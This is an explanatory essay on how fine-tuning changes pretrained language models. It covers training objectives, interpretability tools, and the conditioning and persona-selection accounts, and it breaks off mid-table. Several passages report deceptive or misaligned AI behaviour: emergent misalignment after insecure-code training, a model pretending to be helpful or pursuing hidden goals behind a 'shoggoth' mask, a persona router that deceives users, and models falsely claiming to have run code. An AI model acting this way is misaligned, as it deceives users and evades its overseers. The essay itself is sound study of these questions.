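# What fine-tuning changes inside a pretrained language model, and how theories of it can be tested

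## What fine-tuning is, and what a theory of it has to explain

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a much larger body of data. For a large language model, the earlier phase is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. During pretraining, the network receives trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code. After each batch, an optimizer adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that it predicts the next token a little better. Fine-tuning continues adjusting those weights, using a smaller set of data or rewards chosen for a particular purpose. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) states that the learning rate in fine-tuning, which sets how far one training step moves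 the weights, is often one to three orders of magnitude lower than in pretraining.

A base model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model produces "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and what kind of year 2009 was. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning that base model, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Both models could produce the name. Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning did to the network to change the reply.

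Post-training is the series of fine-tuning stages that turns a base model into an assistant. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 gives an idea of how training is divided between the base model and post-training, because its developers released the data and saved weights for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter model, building the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Post-training's share is growing across the industry, mostly because of reinforcement learning.

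### How developers fine-tune a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects example answers and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{demo}}}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an example answer to it, and $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution the examples come from. The network's weights are $\theta$, the probability that a network with those weights answers $x$ with $y$ is $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers rather than users' questions. They also wrap every conversation in a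 chat template, a fixed set of tokens that mark where the system's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin and end.

The formula does not specify where the answers come from, a point Li and Liu (2026) rightly emphasize in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. Human writers, a stronger model or a long automated search can all supply $y$, and a model trained with the same loss may learn very different things depending on the source.

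Preference optimization works from comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to one prompt. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those choices and uses its score as the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{p_0(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{p_0(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

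where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $p_0$ a frozen reference model (usually the model as it stood when this stage began), $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a positive constant. Only the gap between the two answers counts. Lambert notes a curious side effect: training often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one further, and some of what they lose may go to behaviour that no one rated at all.

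In reinforcement learning (RL) the model generates its own answers and a reward scores them. The standard objective is

$$\max_{q}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of answers from the model in training, $R(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_0$ is again the reference. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\,(q/p_0)$ over answers drawn from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when $q$ gives high probability to answers that were improbable under $p_0$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from $p_0$. The exact solution multiplies each answer's probability under $p_0$ by $\exp(R/\beta)$, then rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta=1$, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's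 odds relative to another answer by about 2.7.

Actual training runs only approximate the solution above. In the family of methods behind Olmo 3, the model produces a group of answers to each prompt and a checker scores them, for instance giving 1 for a correct mathematical result and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score, then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. If all the answers in a group score the same, the differences are all zero and provide no training signal, so the Olmo team discards the group. The team also dropped the KL term, which it describes as common practice, to let the model move further from its starting point. The solution above therefore does not describe that run, although Lambert reviews evidence that training on a model's own answers tends to keep it near its starting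 point even without a penalty.

Fine-tuning recipes have also become longer. In 2026, several developers train a set of specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then train a final model to match them all. "Fine-tuning" covers every one of these steps, though they may not all change a network in the same way.

### The parts of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector and leaves the earlier contents in the sum. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*,

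$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ the contribution of that layer's attention heads and $f_i^{l}$ the contribution of its feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions: each head computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, and copies over a weighted mixture. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function (softmax) turns the logits into probabilities.

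A circuit is a small set of these parts that carries out an identifiable job. The standard example is the induction circuit. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley", split into "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and later "Mr D" appears again. One head has already recorded, at the first "urs", that the previous token was "D". At the new "D", a second head uses that record to locate the first "urs" and raises the logit of "urs".

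Fine-tuning changes the matrices inside these parts. Developers often restrict the change to a low-rank update, $W' = W + BA$. They freeze the original matrix $W$ and train only a tall, thin matrix $B$ and a short, wide matrix $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, they train about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Instruments for looking inside

An activation is the vector that a layer computes for a token, and most interpretability tools work on activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher fits to activations to predict some property of the input. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fitted probes to six open base models and their post-trained versions as the models judged whether German texts came from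 a person or an AI. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

*Steering* is an intervention in which the researcher adds a fixed vector, called a direction, to the model's activations during a run and observes the output. A change in behaviour shows that the direction can produce the effect, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning produced the effect through that direction.

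*Activation patching* comes closer to answering that second question. It involves running two models, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version, on the same prompt, replacing an activation in one run with its counterpart from the other, and checking whether the behaviour transfers too. Laubrock used such swaps in two models with saved weights from each stage. He found that from the middle layers on, the change in authorship judgments was located at the positions after the text, where the question is. But when he joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other, he found that the weights responsible were in the early layers. So there are at least two correct answers to where fine-tuning made this change, one for the activations and one for the weights.

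A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as sarcasm or a programming language. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for two models at once, so researchers can see which features the models share and which belong to only one.

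These instruments can give different results on whether representations survive fine-tuning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, report that autoencoders fitted to a base model typically still work on its post-trained version. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports more mixed results from four tuned variants of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. In a variant tuned on a language-reasoning task, raw activations barely moved. Their cosine similarity to the originals (1 means the same direction) was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22. But the dictionary features computed from those activations drifted steeply as training went on. A feature can presumably keep its meaning while its strength on a given text changes, and an old dictionary may also fit a new model less well.

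### Three facts and five accounts

Any theory of fine-tuning has to explain three observations. About a thousand well-chosen examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover. Most of the features that researchers can identify in a base model remain after post-training, with much the same meaning. And training on a narrow task can sometimes change behaviour far outside that task. For example, a model trained to write insecure code can begin to express hostile aims in ordinary conversation, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

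The second observation is the least certain. Marks and colleagues point out that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current tools would overcount the features that survive fine-tuning. Still, the three observations together fit poorly with two simple accounts of fine-tuning. If it only stored the training examples, its effects would not extend so far beyond them, and if it rebuilt the network, fewer features should remain recognizable.

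Five accounts try to give a better explanation of what fine-tuning changes. In the conditioning account, fine-tuning changes the probabilities a model gives to hidden facts about a text, especially who is speaking, and leaves the rest of its predictive machinery unchanged. In the reweighting account, it makes some of the outputs the base model could already produce more likely and others less likely. In the third account, it activates, strengthens or masks circuits built during pretraining. In the fourth, it shifts the model's activations along a small number of directions. In the fifth, it builds new features and circuits.

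### Four levels of description

Some of these theories are rivals, but they do not all describe the same kind of thing, and much of the argument in this field comes from treating them as if they did.

A claim can concern *output probabilities*: which answers follow which prompts, and how often. Sampling settles it, and nobody has to open the network. A claim about *latent variables* adds a hidden quantity $z$, such as the identity of the speaker, and treats the model's output as a mixture:

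$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

The first factor is the probability of each speaker given the prompt, and the second is the probability that this speaker would give this answer. The next level down is *circuits*, which are the activations and the components that compute them. Claims about directions also belong at this level. The *weights* are the lowest level.

In an invented example, a base model treats a question as coming from a forum where 20% of the people who reply are careful and 80% are careless. Careful people answer correctly nine times in ten and careless people one time in ten, so the model gives the right answer with probability 0.26. After fine-tuning, the proportions are 95% and 5%, and the probability is 0.86. Someone who studies outputs will correctly report that training made an existing answer more likely, and someone who studies latent variables will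 report that only $p(z\mid x)$, the probability of each type of speaker given the question, changed. If a head in a middle layer also now writes a stronger "careful speaker" signal into the residual stream, because of a rank-one change to one matrix, then a claim about circuits and a claim about weights are true as well. The reweighting and conditioning accounts both hold for this model, so a test on this question alone can't distinguish them. A test can do so only when one account implies something the other leaves open, for example that answers on unrelated topics must become more careful too.

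Statements that sound contradictory can also both be right. Jain and colleagues define a model as having a capability if a simple linear readout at some layer recovers the correct result, whatever the model finally outputs. By that definition, a tuned model may stop showing a skill and still have it, so someone who says fine-tuning removed the skill would be right about the model's outputs but wrong about its circuits.

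The size of a change at one level also doesn't determine its size at another. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes work in which updating 0.01% of a model's parameters significantly improved its performance. We can't tell from the size of that update how much the model's outputs or circuits changed. Similarly, the type of training method doesn't determine whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or creates one. Li and Liu argue that SFT and RL are kinds of training signal, while bringing out an ability and creating one are claims about what a model can produce, so either method might do either one.

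The freedom to change levels can make a theory harder to test. Marks and colleagues separate the Assistant, the character whose lines the model generates, from the network that generates them. When an assistant states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, they attribute the mistake to the network's limits and not to the character. That is reasonable for arithmetic. But if every awkward result were explained this way after the fact, no evidence could count against an account of the character.

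## The view that fine-tuning updates the model's estimate of who is speaking

A model can predict the second half of a web page better if it has inferred who wrote it from the first half. Nurses, lawyers, teenagers and spam bots write differently, so pretraining rewards a network for telling them apart. According to the conditioning account, a base model therefore learns to imitate many possible writers and to estimate how likely each is to have written a given text. In this account, fine-tuning changes those probabilities but leaves the writers' knowledge and habits as they were after pretraining.

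The usual word for such a writer is "persona". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what they write.

### The mixture formula

In symbols, the account uses the mixture from the previous section, with $c$ in place of $z$:

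$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid x,c)\,p(c\mid x).$$

Here $c$ is the hidden context of a text, meaning who is writing, and often also when, where and for whom. *R$^2$A* (2026), which concerns ways of giving models a persona at run time, uses the terms persona selection, which corresponds to $p(c\mid x)$, and persona realization, which corresponds to $p(y\mid x,c)$. According to the conditioning account, fine-tuning changes selection but not realization.

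It also says how selection changes. Each training example, a prompt $x_i$ with an answer $y_i$, counts as evidence about the writer, and Bayes' rule gives

$$p_{\text{new}}(c)\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(c)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,c).$$

Suppose a base model, when it answers questions in a certain format, gives 10% probability to a British writer and 90% to an American one. The British writer spells "colour" with a "u" 95% of the time and the American 2% of the time. After one training answer with the British spelling, the probability of the British writer rises to 84%, and after two it is 99.6%. Suppose also that the British writer gives temperatures in Celsius 95% of the time and the American 5%. After the two training answers, the model's rate of Celsius answers has risen from 14% to about 95%, though neither answer mentioned temperature.

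The account is appealing because it explains how a handful of examples can change behaviour on subjects they don't cover. On this account, the examples change the model's estimate of who is speaking, which the model already learned in pretraining to use across many subjects. The result is supposed to resemble a Bayesian update, but training doesn't actually multiply a prior by a likelihood, and the learning rate and the number of passes over the data also affect how far the model moves.

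On this view, a model that seems to have forgotten a skill may still have it but infer the wrong task. Suppose a model stops answering in French after fine-tuning on English legal questions. Training may have destroyed its French, or the model may now give nearly all its probability to English legal documents. In the second case, $p(y\mid x,c)$ for a French writer is intact, and a prompt with enough evidence of a French document should bring the language back.

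*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives the standard argument for the formula. Pretraining pulls the model's distribution towards that of its corpus, and people wrote the vast majority of the corpus, so with enough data and training the model's output approaches that of a mixture of human authors. This argument is only about outputs, and a network could match the mixture without containing anything that corresponds to $p(c\mid x)$.

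*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which the formula holds exactly. A researcher draws a hidden task at random from a known prior, generates a sequence from that task, repeats this many times, and trains a transformer on the resulting sequences. The predictor with the lowest possible loss is the Bayesian one, which averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the sequence so far. A transformer with unlimited data and capacity and perfect optimization would reach that minimum, and a real one approximates it. Web text has no such known prior, so for ordinary language models the mixture is a hypothesis.

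The formula alone also rules out very little. If there is a $c$ for every conceivable pattern of answers, any change to a model counts as a change in $p(c\mid x)$. The account rules out more because it requires that the contexts be ones the base model learned and that each keep the behaviour it had before fine-tuning.

### From prompting to fine-tuning

The idea came out of thinking about prompts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how one might safely use a very capable text predictor. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into text on the internet and then into a training corpus. To predict the camera's output well, the model needs hidden states that stand for things in the world, and it infers those states from the prompt, which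 it treats as an observation. This inference can run backwards in time: if we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that it was already in the ground yesterday.

The inference depends on what the model has already learned. In one of their examples, the model is told that Hubinger himself, who grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area, has left the area. A model that has learned little about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one that has learned a lot about him might infer that there had been an earthquake. If fine-tuning works by the same kind of inference, identical training data should have different effects on base models that have learned different facts.

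Hubinger and colleagues also thought it implausible that a capable model represents only an author. What people write depends on their surroundings, so the model has to represent some of those too. "Who is speaking" is therefore shorthand for a larger hidden situation, and this distinction matters when considering evidence against the account.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes fine-tuning as a way to impose conditions that a prompt can't. Some evidence is too long for a prompt, and supervised fine-tuning can supply it through the weights. The paper regards this as more or less a continuation of pretraining, so the theory can fairly safely be applied to it, unless the data came from the model itself or from a selection process unlike any "camera" (the paper's term for a process that records the world as data). A prompt can also fix particular words, but it can't directly require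 text that a human reader would find helpful. Reinforcement learning can express that condition as a reward.

For RL, proponents of the conditioning account cite a proof by Korbak and colleagues. It shows that when the RL objective includes a KL penalty, its exact solution, given in the previous section, is a Bayesian update with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the log-likelihood. This seems to give the conditioning account mathematical support.

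The theorem is weaker than that, as the mixture formula shows. Put the mixture into the RL solution and both factors change:

$$p'(c\mid x)\propto p(c\mid x)\,Z_c(x),\qquad p'(y\mid x,c)=\frac{p(y\mid x,c)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_c(x)},$$

where $Z_c(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x,c)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$ measures how well writer $c$ tends to score on the prompt. Take the forum from the previous section, with 20% careful people (right nine times in ten) and 80% careless ones (right one time in ten). Let a correct answer earn a reward that multiplies its probability by nine before rescaling. The share of careful people rises from 20% to 53%, as the account would have it. But the careless people are now right half the time instead of a tenth of the time. The update has conditioned on good answers, and it has changed the writers in the process. Only if all of a writer's answers to a prompt earned the same reward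 would realization stay fixed.

The theorem also treats each prompt separately, so it gives the ideal distribution only for prompts that training covers, and most of the interesting behaviour occurs on other prompts. Hubinger and colleagues noted a version of this problem. Rewarding helpfulness might produce a model conditioned on "this is a very helpful AI" or one conditioned on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Both would earn the reward, but they could act very differently on prompts outside training.

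Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that reinforcement learning from human feedback yields a predictor under some condition. They judged it plausible but uncertain, and worried that training might instead produce an agent that itself pursues reward. They described two ways this could happen. A base model has machinery for predicting goal-directed people, and training might keep the goal-seeking core of that machinery and discard the rest, since the model no longer has to predict anyone else. Or the right condition might be so complicated that it would be simpler for a network to pursue a goal and work out what earns reward. The condition's complexity matters because a fine-tuned network has to store the condition in its weights, whereas a prompt supplies it from outside.

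They thought the hypothesis was more likely to hold if the outcome of training depends heavily on where it starts, because training starts from a predictor. Mixing pretraining data into the RL stage, or using a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original, should also make it more likely to hold. The KL reason doesn't apply to recipes without that penalty, such as Olmo 3's.

### The persona selection model

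The fullest recent statement of the view is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, who credit its ideas to earlier essays and papers, starting in 2022. It claims that language models learn during pretraining to simulate many kinds of character, including people and AI systems, both real and fictional. It also claims that post-training refines the language model's picture of one character, the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with this character.

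Proponents of this view start from the observation that a base model can already roughly imitate an assistant. In 2021, Askell and colleagues gave one a prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, followed by a new request. The model continued the text, and the most likely continuation was a helpful reply. No one doubts that this is conditioning. The persona selection model holds that when developers use post-training instead of the fourteen conversations, they are still basically conditioning the model.

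The more formal version of this view has four parts. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, and with it a set of hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. A training pair $(x,y)$ raises the weight of hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer $x$ with $y$ and lowers the weight of the others. After training, the model still has a distribution over possible Assistants, so chance and the conversation so far affect which one appears. Anyone who wants to predict an AI assistant's behaviour should ask what the Assistant, as the trained model represents it, would do.

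Marks and colleagues are careful about what they leave out of this. They don't claim that:

- the Assistant explains everything an AI assistant does;
- post-training teaches nothing new;
- the Assistant is one coherent character in every conversation. A long prompt full of examples in which the Assistant obeys harmful requests can make it obey the next one, and they read this as overwhelming evidence about what sort of Assistant it is;
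- the model always stays in character. Claude Opus 4.5, given a user message that contained only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, replied with many lines of Python, apparently as the rest of a script in which that message was a placeholder;
- the simulation is accurate.

The second of these separates the persona selection model from the pure conditioning account. Its proponents give the example of the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call outside tools. No persona in the pretraining data knew this syntax, so post-training must have taught it, and they describe the model as learning that the Assistant knows it. This goes beyond conditioning, though it may be a sensible description, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. A persona who acquires a skill has changed, which in the formula is a change in $p(y\mid x,c)$.

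Some of the evidence for this view is about generalization. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. This is expected if training data counts as evidence about a character, since descriptions can be evidence just as demonstrations can. Emergent misalignment fits the same pattern, because people who slip vulnerabilities into code are more likely than others to be malicious. It also fits that the misalignment goes away when the training prompts ask for insecure code.

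Some odd behaviour is also evidence for this view. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a half-sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model completed it with "making paperclips", the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded any of this, and that the models drew on the people and AIs in their pretraining text.

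I suspect few people would dispute that last part.

The anecdotes show that pretraining text still influences a tuned model, but every account except the most radical version of new construction is consistent with that. For example, human-sounding claims that no one penalized would also survive if fine-tuning only made some of the base model's outputs more likely and others less likely. The Pangolin result is more useful, because explaining it requires some link between how a speaker is described and how that speaker behaves. Nearly all of these results came before the essay, so they test the theory only weakly.

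### From operating system to shoggoth

Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. These views differ mainly in whether anything besides a persona has goals.

The operating system view is at one end of the range. On this view, the network is a neutral simulation engine and the Assistant is a person inside the simulation. The Assistant may pursue goals, but the engine has none, just as the laws of physics have none when a person acts. In the strict form, a fine-tuned model is still purely a predictor, and fine-tuning has only changed which Assistant it predicts. A relaxed form allows small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content in whatever the engine produces. In the mixture, fine-tuning under the strict form changes only $p(c\mid x)$, while a filter changes $p(y\mid x,c)$ for every $c$.

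The router view is an intermediate position, in which post-training builds a new mechanism for choosing personas. In one example, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable in general but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could comply by simulating an Alice who lies, or by simulating Alice most of the time and switching to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its user even though neither character is lying, because Bob really doesn't know what happened.

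The router's switch to Bob changes $p(c\mid x)$ and leaves every $p(y\mid x,c)$ as it was, so it satisfies the conditioning account as stated at the start, that fine-tuning changes *only* the selection of personas. But it conflicts with the version in which fine-tuning changes that selection by Bayesian updating, because the switch isn't an inference about who is speaking. Nothing about a question on the Olympics suggests a speaker whose knowledge ends in 2020.

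On the most extreme view, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to achieve them, but might stop playing it in unusual circumstances. People in the field call such a network a shoggoth, after a shapeless alien monster from horror fiction, and often draw it wearing a smiling mask. If this view is right, the mixture formula could still describe the model's ordinary output, but not what produces it.

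Two other possibilities don't fall on this line. Another humanlike persona might be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet, and might distort the part for its own reasons. Or the model might be simulating a story in which the Assistant is a character. If that story is one where a helpful machine goes bad, the plot would lead the Assistant to turn bad even though it had no plan to.

They expect personas to explain a lot because personas are easy to reuse. A base model has already learned to simulate people with all sorts of goals in all sorts of situations, and developers mostly train assistants to act as a helpful, knowledgeable person could. Gradient descent would probably adapt this existing machinery before it built a second set, much as evolution made wings and flippers out of the same forelimb bones. They expect one part of the case, that post-training adds little, to weaken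 as post-training grows. They also report that the persona account didn't become a noticeably worse guide in 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

### Why its authors reject strict conditioning

Marks and colleagues call the strict thesis "fine-tuning = conditioning" and find it somewhat too strong for the evidence, mainly because of an experiment with a coin.

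The researchers wrote the beginning of a message in which a *user* asks for one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the task is to work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, which is among the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers. If it lands tails, the task is to write a program that calculates how much poison to put in a city's water supply, which is among those it least prefers. The text stops just before the user gives the result of the flip. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

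They repeated the test on fifty prompts, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred tasks and swapping heads and tails. The effect persisted across these prompts. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically assigned each side of the coin a probability of around 50%.

After fine-tuning, the Assistant's preferences influenced the coin-flip reports that the model generated for the user, though they should affect neither how a coin lands nor how a user reports it. If fine-tuning had only updated the model's beliefs about the Assistant, the user's turns should not have changed.

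Refusals also occur outside conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time it was given a document headed as instructions for making anthrax, with the first step filled in and no sign of a conversation. A third reason is that tuned models contain some features that their base models lack, though in one comparison these made up less than 1% of the total.

However, tuned models mostly behave like base models outside a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were a string in a programming notebook's file, filling in the notebook's settings instead of writing a poem. An agent pursuing helpfulness or any other goal would be unlikely to do that, and the researchers take it as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

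Several views could explain the coin result. A shoggoth might have adopted the Assistant's preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits might have spread to the other characters, including the user. Or the model might have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers.

The last explanation would reconcile the coin result with the conditioning account. If $c$ is the speaker, the result counts against strict conditioning. But if $c$ is the whole situation, as Hubinger and colleagues had it, training might have raised the probability of worlds where the Assistant never has to help a poisoner, and the coin is one more observation from such a world. In that case, other chance events, such as dice, the weather or which of two users logs in, should also favour the Assistant, in proportion to how strongly the base model already associated such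 outcomes with stories of that kind.

### Prompts as evidence and steering as a change of prior

The conditioning account would be more convincing if someone could write the update as a formula and use it to make quantitative predictions. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) have done this for two other ways of changing a model's behaviour, in-context learning and activation steering, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

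They considered a target persona $c$ and its complement $c'$, which covers any behaviour that doesn't match. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of log odds, where the evidence adds to the prior:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

Examples in a prompt supply the second term. Steering, they proposed, changes the first, and so makes the persona more or less likely whatever the prompt contains. With $N$ examples and a steering vector of strength $m$, the log odds become

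$$a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial leaning, $a$ the effect of one unit of steering, $\gamma$ the weight of the evidence, and $\alpha$ the rate at which further examples lose their force. A standard S-shaped function turns the log odds into a probability. The persona takes over when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

$$N^*=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

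With the invented values $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, an unsteered model has even odds of showing the persona at 36 examples. It shows the persona about 12% of the time at 16 examples and about 88% at 64. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers the number of examples needed for even odds to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. A small amount of steering can therefore make a large difference to how many examples it takes to change the model's behaviour.

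The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and five personas: a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would make each one. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a general tendency to agree couldn't be mistaken for the persona. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers in character.

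They fitted the four constants to the data for some steering strengths and used them to predict the model's probabilities at the others. The predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at $r=0.98$ on average, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at $r=0.97$. The equation also worked for a task without personas, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news.

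A high correlation is weak evidence when both curves are S-shaped and rise together. Stronger evidence is that the effects of the two interventions add, with steering shifting the learning curve left or right as a change of prior should. A perfect Bayesian would give the hundredth independent example as much weight as the first. These models don't, so the researchers adopted a discount from earlier work and fitted the constant $\alpha$, which sets its size. The equation describes average behaviour and holds only for moderate steering. In one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

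Related work suggests that a model's activations carry something like $p(c\mid x)$. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same mixture formula and asks a model, after each sentence of a story, how happy, sad or frightening the story is so far. Linear probes on activations recorded before the model saw these questions predicted its ratings well. The hidden variable here is the story's mood rather than a speaker's identity, but the model tracked it continuously.

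Both studies change what goes into the model or what happens during a run while keeping the weights fixed, so neither tests fine-tuning. They make it more plausible that language models perform the kind of inference the conditioning account needs, but they don't show whether gradient descent works through that inference.

The equation suggests a test. Researchers can measure how the probability of a persona rises with the number of examples in the prompt, both for a base model and for a fine-tuned version of it. If fine-tuning only changed the prior, the two curves should differ in $b$ but share the same $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. A difference in $\gamma$ would mean that the same example is now stronger or weaker evidence about who is speaking. Fine-tuning would then have changed what the personas are likely to write, which would contradict the conditioning account.

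## The view that fine-tuning reweights outputs the model could already produce

The reweighting account concerns only the probabilities of answers that the base model could already give. It doesn't use hidden variables, such as a speaker's identity, which the conditioning account depends on. For reinforcement learning, an exact formula describes the ideal case.

### Deriving the formula

For a single prompt $x$ and reference model $p_0$, the RL objective from the first section, with its averages written out as sums, is

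$$J(q)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)-\beta\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The reward can be written as a logarithm, $R=\beta\log e^{R/\beta}$, and the two sums then merge into one:

$$J(q)=-\beta\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, fixes that:

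$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Putting $q^*$ back into the objective gives

$$J(q)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(q\,\|\,q^*\right).$$

The first term is the same for every $q$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest at $q=q^*$. Statisticians call $q^*$ an exponential tilt of $p_0$.

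Li and Liu use the formula to compare two answers, $y_a$ and $y_b$:

$$\log\frac{q^*(y_a\mid x)}{q^*(y_b\mid x)}=\log\frac{p_0(y_a\mid x)}{p_0(y_b\mid x)}+\frac{R(x,y_a)-R(x,y_b)}{\beta}.$$

A rare answer becomes more likely than a common one when its extra reward, divided by $\beta$, exceeds the gap between their log probabilities under $p_0$. An answer with zero probability under $p_0$ stays at zero whatever its reward. Two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so if the base model gives one correct proof three times as often as another, the ideal tuned model does too.

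### How a smooth change can look like a new skill

Suppose the base model gives a correct answer 1% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0. The formula gives the probability of a correct answer after training, and the last column repeats the calculation for a starting probability of one in a million.

| $\beta$ | Share after training, from 1% | Share after training, from one in a million |
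|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
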